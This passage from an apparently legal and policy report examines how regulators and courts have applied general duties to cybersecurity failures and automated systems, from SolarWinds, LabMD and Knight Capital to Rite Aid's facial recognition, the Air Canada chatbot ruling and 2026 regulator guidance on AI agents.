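A month later, a judge considered the same theory in the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to its software, which the company unknowingly sent to thousands of customers. The attack came to light in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging fraud and failures of internal control. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on 18 July 2024.

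Engelmayer held that the word "accounting" limits the provision to controls over a company's financial accounts. He reasoned that the SEC's reading would let the agency regulate almost anything that protects company property, including padlocks on storage sheds. Wyndham had made a similar objection about hotel locks and banana peels, but it failed because the word "unfair" has no such limit.

Engelmayer also dismissed a claim that SolarWinds' system for getting information to the people responsible for disclosure was defective. Staff had misjudged how serious some earlier incidents were, but he did not accept that such errors were enough to show a defect in the system.

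Part of the fraud claim survived, covering what SolarWinds's website security statement said about its access controls and passwords (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*). The SEC could therefore still pursue a company for misdescribing its security to investors, much as the FTC pursues companies that break promises to consumers, but it could not use the accounting provision to require good security from a company that had made no promises about it.

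No court decided whether the surviving claims were true. The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the whole case with prejudice, so it cannot sue again over the same conduct. The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and adds that it does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement to dismiss does not explain what may have changed since July.

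R.R. Donnelley settled in June 2024 over a reading of the law that a federal judge rejected 30 days later. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the company also settled a separate charge about disclosure procedures, so it might have had to pay something anyway. Still, the ruling shows that a settlement is not a reliable statement of the law.

### Flaws that had not hurt anyone

In January 2017 the FTC accused D-Link Systems, which sells internet routers and cameras, of unfair and deceptive practices. It alleged that security flaws in the devices could let attackers reach tax returns and other sensitive files. In September Judge James Donato of the federal trial court in San Francisco dismissed the unfairness claim but allowed the FTC to revise and refile it.

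D-Link, like Wyndham, lost the argument that the FTC's power over unfair practices does not cover data security. Donato accepted that it can, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Sends FTC Back to the Drawing Board in D-Link Complaint* (2017). The claim still failed on the first of the three statutory conditions, substantial injury. Donato wrote that the FTC had not identified one person whose files an attacker had opened, whose camera an attacker had taken over, or who had suffered "even simple annoyance and inconvenience", in a passage quoted in Morrison Mahoney's *U.S. District Court Dismisses FTC’s D-Link Unfairness Claim in Enforcement Action*. The FTC had said that the flaws existed since 2011, which meant about six years without a known victim.

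The FTC can sue before a theft occurs, but it must allege facts that make injury likely, and Donato thought it had alleged only a "mere possibility of injury". Another article in the National Law Review reports that he contrasted the complaint sharply with those that had survived in other data security cases. In Wyndham's case, the FTC had alleged actual fraud.

Donato suggested that the FTC could repair the claim by arguing that people who paid for a device less secure than advertised had already lost money, and that small losses add up across many buyers. The FTC instead went ahead with the three of its five deception claims that had survived, and settled in 2019. The settlement included no finding of liability, as the Cause of Action Institute, which represented D-Link, stresses in *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems Includes No Finding*.

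The ruling leaves the FTC in a weak position against a product that is dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone. ASIC and the FCA do not have this problem because they do not have to show injury.

### An order to be reasonable

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. She had set her documents folder to be shared, so anyone on a network of two to five million people could download its contents. One 1,718-page file contained personal information on 9,300 people, including their Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes.

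Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in February 2008. It then offered to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were searching for and downloading the file. LabMD refused and removed LimeWire. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file through an entity that Tiversa had created so that the agency's formal demand for documents would not name Tiversa.

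The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in 2013, and unlike Wyndham or D-Link, LabMD got a full hearing on the evidence. An administrative law judge at the FTC heard the case and dismissed the complaint because the agency had not shown that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. The FTC's commissioners, who had voted to bring the case, reviewed the decision and reversed it. They found that disclosing the file was itself a harm to privacy, and that leaving it exposed on LimeWire was likely to cause substantial injury. They ordered LabMD, which by then had stopped operating, to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least 20 years.

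LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, which cancelled the order in 2018. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018) wrote for the court that an order carrying heavy penalties must tell the company specifically what to stop doing. Each day of a continuing violation could cost LabMD up to $41,484, but the order prohibited no particular act and required LabMD to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

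Tjoflat explained the problem by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. The FTC complains to a judge that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert says that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert says that it does. The order does not mention x, so the judge cannot find a clear violation. If the judge orders LabMD to adopt x anyway, the FTC can return to ask for y and then z, and the judge would end up managing the company's security on the FTC's behalf.

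This reasoning is persuasive about orders but does not transfer easily to the duty behind them. In ordinary negligence cases, judges routinely choose between competing experts, and they need only decide which account is more likely to be right. In Tjoflat's scenario, the FTC wants a court to punish a company for disobeying an order, so it has to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence. A standard too vague for that purpose may still be usable for deciding whether the company was careless.

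The Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's weak security was an unfair practice, without deciding whether the company had been careless. The court said that an unfair practice must cause injury and also offend some well-established policy in the Constitution, a statute or judge-made law, and it took the policy here to be the law of negligence. On that view, courts would measure data security under section 5 by the same standard of care that Learned Hand applied to the tugs. The law review comment *Policing Cyberspace* argues that the court added to the confusion about how far the FTC's authority goes by raising the question without settling it.

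Tjoflat pointed out that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it might have obtained an enforceable order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. That order would not have addressed LabMD's other alleged weaknesses, which included untrained staff and operating systems that their makers no longer supported. The FTC responded to the ruling by making its later orders more detailed. A regulator in this position has to turn a general duty into specific rules for one company before that company breaks them.

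### A rule that asked for less

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces American rules on the privacy and security of health data. In 2012 a thief stole an unencrypted laptop from a faculty member of M.D. Anderson, a cancer centre at the University of Texas, and a trainee lost an unencrypted USB drive. A visiting researcher lost another drive in 2013. The three devices held data on more than 34,000 people.

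The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) imposed a penalty of $4,348,000 on the M.D. Anderson cancer centre for breaking two rules. One required it to "implement a mechanism to encrypt" electronic health data, and the other prohibited it from disclosing the data without permission. After the centre lost two appeals within HHS, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, cancelled the penalty.

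Oldham (2021), in *M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. Department of Health and Human Services*, held that the cancer centre had complied with the encryption rule. It had a policy requiring staff to encrypt portable devices, gave them a tool for doing it and trained them to use it. This met the rule's requirement for "a mechanism", even though three people had not used it and M.D. Anderson could have enforced the policy more rigorously. Oldham reasoned that, on HHS's argument, an organisation that paid for military-grade encryption on a million USB drives would break the rule if an accident at the factory left three unencrypted. If HHS wanted to require a particular level of effort, Oldham wrote, it could propose a rule to that effect.

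The disclosure claim failed because HHS could not show that anyone outside M.D. Anderson had received the information. The Fifth Circuit read "disclosure" to mean an act of making something known to somebody, so losing a USB drive did not count.

Two further grounds concerned the penalty. M.D. Anderson had shown that HHS imposed no penalty at all on another hospital group, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients, and HHS never explained the difference. HHS had also misread the maximum. For violations without wilful neglect, Congress had capped the total at $100,000 a year for each rule. HHS had charged the cancer centre under the encryption rule for three calendar years and under the disclosure rule for two:

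(3 + 2) × $100,000 = $500,000

The penalty was nearly nine times that. After M.D. Anderson went to court, HHS conceded that it could defend no more than $450,000.

M.D. Anderson's own reports for 2010 and 2011, before the losses, had listed the encryption of data on mobile media as a key risk that was "currently not mitigated", according to Mondaq. This would have been damaging evidence under Britain's Principle 3, much as the recommendations of Nationwide's own staff were. It did not matter in M.D. Anderson's case because the rule required only that a mechanism exist.

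The case therefore shows a weakness of specific rules more than of general duties, because a company can satisfy the exact words of a specific rule and still run an obvious risk. The health data regulations also contain a broader duty to reduce security risks to a reasonable and appropriate level, but HHS did not base the penalty on that duty. If it had, HHS would have had to say what M.D. Anderson should have done and by when, and M.D. Anderson would have found it much harder to defend itself by producing a policy.

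### Directors and bad faith

Shareholders have tried to hold company directors liable under another broad duty, which is to make a good-faith effort to oversee the business. Directors have this duty under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. The leading case, from 1996, concerned the health care company Caremark. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf have to show bad faith, which generally means that the directors had no system at all for learning about serious risks, or had one and knowingly ignored what they learned from it.

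Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016, and in 2018 it discovered that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation database since 2014. It first estimated that the breach affected up to 500 million guests. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery held that shareholders had sued too late over the purchase, and she dismissed their complaint about what happened afterwards. Marriott's directors had received regular reports on cybersecurity, and managers were working on the weaknesses with outside consultants. The shareholders relied partly on the payment card industry's security standards, which are not law. Will reasoned that bad faith requires a deliberate failure to act, not just a flawed effort to deal with a risk.

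SolarWinds' directors had a weaker record. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack came to light. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock still dismissed the claim in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, one of which had received a briefing on it. Glasscock thought this reporting was poor but did not think it amounted to bad faith. He also noted that successful claims of this kind had involved directors who allowed their company to break the law, and the shareholders had not identified a law that SolarWinds itself had broken. He doubted that directors could be liable just for failing to oversee a business risk, though he did not rule it out in extreme cases. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

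These rulings mostly concern how badly a director must behave to be liable, so they imply little about what security a company needs. They may also protect directors less as regulators succeed elsewhere. If poor cybersecurity is itself a breach of a general duty, as it now is for Australian licensees, directors who knowingly let it continue are allowing the company to break the law, and Glasscock's distinction between business risk and illegality would help them less.

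### Contested cases that regulators won

Regulators have also won contested cases, though seldom over whether a company's security was adequate. The FTC's clearest victory is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where customers could create and send cheques. It did little to confirm that customers owned the bank accounts they named, and fraudsters used it to write cheques on other people's accounts. Qchex accounts that Neovi later froze for fraud had produced about 155,000 cheques, with a total face value of more than $400 million.

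Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment for the FTC because Neovi had created a service open to fraud and kept running it without adequate checks despite many complaints. This is a final decision that a company acted unfairly by operating an unsafe system. It rests on the view that a company can be responsible for harm that criminals commit, which the Third Circuit also took in Wyndham's case five years later. The FTC had an easier case than it would in a typical data breach, because the victims and their losses were clear and Neovi knew about them.

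A British case under a different law is a closer parallel to the trial that RI Advice avoided. In 2020 the data protection regulator fined DSG Retail, an electronics retailer, £500,000 after attackers put malicious software on 5,390 of its tills. The law then in force required "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect personal data, which is about as broad as "adequate risk management systems". DSG appealed. In 2022 the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that hears appeals against regulators, agreed that DSG's security measures were not good enough to meet the duty, but halved the fine to £250,000. Further appeals concerned whether card numbers without names were personal data once the thieves had them.

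### Would RI Advice or FIIG have won?

Most of the American defences would not have worked against ASIC. RI Advice and FIIG could not have escaped liability by arguing that no client losses had been proven, as D-Link did, although that would have helped to reduce a penalty. ASIC also does not have to prove bad faith, as the Delaware shareholders had to.

An argument like the one that defeated the SEC would have had a slightly better chance. Paragraph (a) covers the financial services a firm provides under its licence, and a firm could say that storing copies of clients' passports is not a financial service. ASIC would answer that advisers and brokers cannot serve clients without collecting their information. The argument also would not apply to paragraph (h), because "risk management systems" has no limiting word like "accounting".

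M.D. Anderson's defence depended on the words "a mechanism". FIIG had firewalls, detection software and written policies, so it could have satisfied a rule that required only some mechanism for protecting data. But the Australian rule uses the word "adequate", which allows a judge to ask how well those measures worked. Justice Derrington shared the Fifth Circuit's worry that a regulator might treat any lapse as a breach, so ASIC would have had to prove a pattern of weakness. It had evidence of one in both of its cases.

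The LabMD ruling raises the more serious difficulty, because RI Advice and ASIC had each commissioned expert reports and a trial would have looked much like Tjoflat's contest between two experts. Under Justice Rofe's test, a judge could resolve that contest by asking which expert better describes what a reasonable specialist would do. ASIC would have needed to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, although Australian courts look for stronger evidence when the allegation is serious. It had also set out its allegations in great detail, while the FTC had described LabMD's failures in seven general paragraphs.

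If FIIG had fought the case, ASIC could have lost on particular measures and still won. It would have struggled to justify some of the exact figures in the agreed list, but would have had little trouble proving the most basic failures. FIIG would have given up its discount for cooperating in exchange for a shorter list of failures, which would probably have been a bad trade.

RI Advice had better prospects. Its lawyers could have argued that a reasonable expert would expect the company to need several years to improve security across so many businesses it did not own. ASIC would then have needed evidence about how quickly comparable licensees had made similar improvements.

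The order against RI Advice could also have been challenged, because it left consultants to identify any further measures instead of specifying them. RI Advice had agreed to the order, but a firm that had fought and lost could have objected, as LabMD did, that nobody could tell in advance what would count as complying with it. ASIC can avoid this objection by seeking a penalty, which punishes past conduct and requires no instructions about the future.

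## Have general duties already been enforced against automated systems?

Regulators have enforced general duties against firms whose automated systems recognised faces, decided on loans or traded shares. An airline passenger has also won a small claim over a chatbot. None of these systems was an AI agent in the full sense. The trading systems came closest, because they split large orders and sent the pieces to stock exchanges without anyone approving each one.

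| Case | System | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2013 | Software that sent share orders to exchanges | A specific US rule on access to markets | Settled for $12 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Facial recognition in shops | US ban on unfair practices | Settled, with a five-year ban on using it for surveillance |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 | Customer service chatbot | Canadian negligence law | Contested; the airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages |
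| Citigroup Global Markets, 2024 | Order entry and trading algorithms | British principles, plus specific rules on algorithmic trading | Settled for £61.6 million in total |
| Earnest Operations, 2025 | Models that decided on student loans | Massachusetts consumer protection and fair lending law | Settled for $2.5 million |

### Face matches that nobody had tested

Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and software scored how closely each face matched a picture in a database of tens of thousands of people Rite Aid suspected of crime or other misconduct. If the score passed a threshold, employees received an alert on their phones with instructions, usually to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts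 generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

The FTC (2023) alleged in a federal court complaint that the facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another store, they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

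According to the FTC, Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before deploying it or during a pilot. It did not ask either of its two suppliers for test results, although the first supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people. It loaded blurry and badly lit pictures into the database, against its own policy. Employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two thirds of them, so the company could not work out how often the system was wrong. An internal presentation that recommended expanding the programme identified one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

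Rite Aid told employees to act on a match from the software only if they believed it was accurate. But it had not taught them how to compare faces, and in nearly all cases it did not check that they had received even the one or two hours of training its policy required. The FTC therefore treated the human check as one of the failures rather than a safeguard.

Rite Aid had a better argument about injury, the first part of the test for unfairness. The FTC's 1980 policy statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and much of the harm in the complaint was humiliation and distress. The FTC also alleged harms that are harder to dismiss, including that employees searched customers and stopped them from buying medicine. Rite Aid, then bankrupt, settled, so no judge ruled on the point. Progressive Grocer reported that the company disagreed with the allegations about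 facial recognition.

The FTC's announced terms for Rite Aid included no fine for the facial recognition failures. The company had to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years and delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If it deploys a similar system later, it must have safeguards in place and shut the system down if it cannot control the risks. This order was unusually severe, because most of the FTC's data security settlements let a company continue the same activity under better controls.

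The FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data security order. That order did not cover the accuracy of facial recognition, so the FTC could rely only on the general ban on unfair practices for that issue. The case is therefore the closest American precedent for action against a firm that buys an AI system and deploys it without checking whether it works.

### A lending model with a yardstick

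Earnest Operations is a student loan company that used AI models to decide whether to lend to applicants and on what terms. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, which means a worse effect on one group of people even when the same rule applies to everyone.

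One of Earnest's models used the average default rate among borrowers from an applicant's college. The attorney general said this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Earnest also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and trained its models on what the office called arbitrary human decisions. The settlement requires Earnest to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on its use of AI and report regularly to the attorney general on its compliance.

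In its settlement with the lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the company breached the state's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices by failing to guard against unequal outcomes in its "Algorithmic and Judgmental Underwriting". Judgmental underwriting means lending decisions made by people. The duty applied in the same way whether a model or an employee made the decision, so the state did not need a separate legal theory for AI.

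The Earnest case relied on a definition of a bad outcome that fair lending law had supplied long before lenders used AI. Lenders were already familiar with the idea that they should check their decisions for unequal effects. Many uses of AI agents have no comparable standard. If an agent deletes a client's files or sends a foolish email, a regulator has to establish what a careful firm would have tested for, and may have no settled law to borrow from. The Earnest case is good evidence that a general statute covers automated decisions, but weaker evidence of what the statute requires when no other law has defined the harm.

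### Warnings that a trader could click through

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London-based securities firm, meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value, and created a basket worth $444 billion.

According to the FCA's final notice, the order system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. Most were soft warnings, which the trader could override all at once without scrolling down, and did. Two hard limits, which no trader could override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. The remaining $196 billion went to CitiSmart, an algorithmic trading system, which rejected another $7 billion and began selling the rest in small pieces. Other controls suspended $163 billion of those orders. The trader noticed and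 cancelled everything about 15 minutes after placing the order, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. The FCA's main criticism was that the London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. Such a limit would have stopped the order completely. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and the London desk added one 11 days after the incident. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the cargo owners could point to other tugs that had working radios. Here the same bank was already using the precaution, which made it very hard to call the limit impractical or unknown.

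The FCA also criticised how Citigroup set its controls and monitored the algorithm's trades. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended orders after a sharp price movement, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%, and did not review the change until after the incident. On the morning of the incident, the desk responsible for monitoring the trades had passed its duties to another team because of staff leave, and that team did not act on 284 alerts. A separate monitoring system had filtered out nearly all the alerts about suspended orders.

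The PRA fined Citigroup as well. In its final notice, the PRA stressed that it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018, as had Citigroup's own audit staff. It also found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but had never followed a trade through all of them. This criticism would apply to many AI agents, since an agent typically works across several programs and a mistake in one can pass into the next.

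The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to the FCA's announcement.

The Citigroup case is weaker evidence than the TSB fines that broad principles apply to automated systems, because neither regulator relied on principles alone. The FCA found breaches of Principles 2 and 3 and of a rule requiring firms that use algorithmic trading to have effective controls against erroneous orders. The PRA relied on three of its Fundamental Rules and two specific rules, one of which requires full testing of trading systems. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

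In its Citigroup notice, the FCA listed the missing limits under both the principles and the trading rule, but it listed the badly designed pop-up window and the thinly staffed monitoring desk only under the principles. Those two failures are the most likely to recur with AI agents. If a firm says that a person approves everything its agent does, but the requests arrive hundreds at a time in a window that the person can dismiss with one click, a regulator could use the notice to argue that the approval is not a control.

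### What a specific rule makes easier to prove

Ten years earlier, a trading failure at the American broker Knight Capital cost far more. In 2003 Knight stopped using code called Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the function that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, without retesting the code. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

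When trading opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and could not stop. In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades and took on billions of dollars of unwanted positions, on which it lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its system had sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to them.

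Knight settled with the SEC for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case under the SEC's market access rule, which took effect in 2011 and requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) goes through the rule part by part.

| What the rule requires | What the SEC found | What proving it involves |
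|---|---|---|
| Controls that stop orders once the firm reaches a preset capital limit | Knight's main monitoring tool could only display positions after the trades | Checking whether the limit could block an order |
| A written description of the controls | Knight's document left out a whole trading desk until July 2012 | Comparing the document with the business |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | The certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply | Reading the certificate |
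| Controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access | Nobody had to check the technician's work | Deciding what a careful broker would do |

A regulator relying only on a general duty would have to argue each of these points as a matter of reasonable care, whereas the rule let the SEC prove several of them from documents. The certificate is the clearest example. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls complied, but still found a breach.

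The rule also did not require the SEC to prove injury. Knight itself bore most of the loss, and although its trades moved share prices, some other investors got better prices and some got worse ones. Under the American ban on unfair practices, the FTC would have had to show substantial harm to consumers, which would have been hard on these facts.

But the rule did not mention the mistake that started the disaster. It does not specifically require a second technician to check that new software is on every server, or a broker to delete old code. For those failures, the SEC relied on the rule's broad requirement that controls be reasonably designed, and reasoned that a simple double-check could have prevented the losses. That sounds like hindsight, but Knight's position was weak because other groups in the firm had written procedures for installing code. A specific rule therefore helps a regulator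 most with the failures its drafters foresaw, and for other failures even the market access rule works like a general duty.

The SEC's order also faults Knight for responding too narrowly to an earlier error. In October 2011, one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send out bad orders. The PRA later counted Citigroup's earlier trading incidents against it in much the same way.

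### The airline that disowned its chatbot

All four firms above settled. The only contested ruling among these cases is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within that period, but got no refund.

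The tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and carelessly made, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

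This part of the ruling should apply readily to AI agents, because a firm cannot pass responsibility to software that has no legal existence apart from the firm. The finding that Air Canada was careless is much less secure. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked or what it had done to keep the chatbot accurate, so Rivers had little evidence beyond the wrong answer. A firm that could show it had tested the system thoroughly, tracked its errors and corrected them quickly would have a real defence, because negligence law does not require every answer to be right.

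Neither side argued the case very thoroughly. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline did not supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a specialist mailing list, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. The ruling does not bind courts, and the sum was small. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

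### The FTC's reversal over Rytr

In December 2025, however, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing company. Inside Privacy reports that this was the first FTC action to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for the agency to review all its final orders and drop or change any that unduly burden AI innovation.

The FTC's original complaint, from September 2024, alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive consumers, and that offering a tool that could generate large numbers of reviews, regardless of their accuracy, was unfair in itself. The FTC rejected both theories in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. It said the complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one, or that Rytr knew or should have known of any deception. On unfairness, it said the complaint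 had not shown that consumers were injured or likely to be, and had not accounted for the tool's legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit.

Most of this reasoning is an ordinary application of the statute. A judge dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim against D-Link for the same lack of injury in 2017, well before the AI Action Plan existed. The reasoning also doesn't affect the Rite Aid theory, because Rite Aid used its system on its own customers and the FTC could identify harm to particular people, while Rytr sold a tool that other people might misuse.

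Still, the decision to set aside the Rytr order is evidence of retreat. The FTC chose to reopen a settled case, partly because of the AI Action Plan. The plan's instruction to review old orders has no exception for deployers, so it also covers the Rite Aid order. Neither of the two commissioners who set aside the Rytr order was at the agency when it voted 3–0 to act against Rite Aid.

The FTC did say that it would keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that mislead consumers about what their AI can do. Its example was a January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". That case concerned exaggerated advertising, so it does not show whether the current FTC would bring another case like Rite Aid's, against a company that made no false claims but deployed a system it had never tested.

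## What do regulators say general duties require of firms that use AI agents?

During 2026, regulators in Australia and Britain said what they expect of financial firms that use AI, and several of their statements addressed AI agents by name. The regulators relied on existing duties and wrote no new rules for agents. Government security agencies also published technical advice on agents. None of these documents binds a court, but a regulator could use several of them to show what a careful firm would have done.

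### APRA's letter on firms' own AI

The most detailed statement comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it looked at how a group of large firms used AI, and in April 2026 it wrote to every firm it supervises about the weaknesses it had found (APRA, 2026).

APRA found that firms had not adjusted their access controls, which determine who may open which files and accounts, to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents". For example, if an investment adviser's agent logs in with an employee's account, it can open everything the employee can, whether or not its task requires it. The agent's actions are also recorded under the employee's name, so after a fraudulent payment, the firm may not be able to tell whether a person or the software made it.

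APRA also criticised how firms checked that their AI worked. They often tested a sample of results at one point in time, which APRA considered a poor method for models that change and can get worse. Some invented figures show a further problem with small samples. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments a year and gets one in a thousand wrong. An auditor who checks 50 payments chosen at random has this chance of finding at least one error:

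1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The audit would probably miss all of the roughly 100 payments that had gone wrong. Even a clean result would be weak evidence of how the agent would perform next month if the supplier updated the model in the meantime. APRA found that few firms monitored their AI continuously and that many audit teams lacked the skills to examine agents.

Boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries. Some firms depended on one supplier for many uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace a critical supplier. Many firms had only a written policy or checks after the event to deal with staff using AI tools without approval, and no technical barrier to prevent misuse.

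APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, control what agents can do, involve people in high-risk decisions and assess risks before deployment. It also expects them to monitor AI continuously, and more closely for more important uses. If AI supports a critical operation, the firm needs a credible way to carry on without it.

APRA calls its framework "technology and vendor agnostic" and also faults firms for treating AI as "just another technology". These positions are consistent because the duty to manage risk is the same for an agent as for a database, but a test that is adequate for a database may not be enough for an agent. APRA warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. It issued this warning without waiting for new rules,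 though it may still write some.

APRA's letter does not interpret section 912A. APRA enforces its own standards, and most of the firms it supervises are exempt from the risk management duty in paragraph (h). It does not supervise advice businesses like RI Advice. However, ASIC has since suggested that licensees consider the letter, so an expert witness could reasonably cite it in a case under section 912A. A small adviser could reply that APRA based its findings on some of the country's largest firms.

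### ASIC's letter on attackers who use AI

On 8 May 2026 ASIC (2026) wrote to licensees and directors about a different danger, that criminals can use powerful AI models to attack firms. ASIC expects attackers to test existing controls more often and to combine small weaknesses that would once have been fairly harmless on their own. It advised them to get the basics right by reviewing who has access to what, installing security updates promptly, rehearsing their response to an attack and managing risks from suppliers.

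ASIC has told every licensee that cyber risk management must be "demonstrably effective" and proportionate to the business. It cited the FIIG judgment, an agreed case, as authority.

The letter also shows how a general duty can become stricter without a change in wording. FIIG and ASIC had treated 30 days as enough time to fix serious software flaws. ASIC now warns that AI helps people find and exploit flaws faster, and tells firms to consider the difficulties that daily updates may cause. It sets no new deadline, but a firm that still takes 30 days can no longer assume that the 30-day figure from FIIG's case protects it.

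In the letter, ASIC asked boards to oversee how their firms assess emerging risks, including those from AI, and suggested using AI for defence. It did not explain what a firm should let its own agents do, but some of the advice is useful for agents, particularly the instruction to rely on evidence such as test results and not just on assurances.

ASIC had earlier examined licensees' own use of AI in *Beware the gap* (REP 798), an October 2024 report. It reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 licensees and found that nearly half of the licensees had no policies that considered fairness to consumers or bias. ASIC reminded licensees that existing obligations, including the duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly, apply to AI. The report's data dated from the end of 2023, before firms used agents widely, so it is better evidence that licensees knew section 912A covered AI than of what the section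 requires for agents.

### The FCA explains its existing rules

In Britain, the FCA has long said that it will not write rules specifically for AI. In January 2026 it launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services. The review's report made seven recommendations and left two main regimes unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. One regime covers senior managers, and the PRA fined Carlos Abarca under rules of this kind. The other is the Consumer Duty, which the FCA added as a twelfth Principle in 2023. The Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and its supporting rules require them to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

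Freshfields (2026) reports that the FCA's Mills Review found the current framework a strong foundation but expected AI to put it under growing pressure as systems move from assisting people to acting for them. The review recommended a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation. Freeths, another law firm, warns clients in *FCA's Mills Review* not to read this as a light-touch approach.

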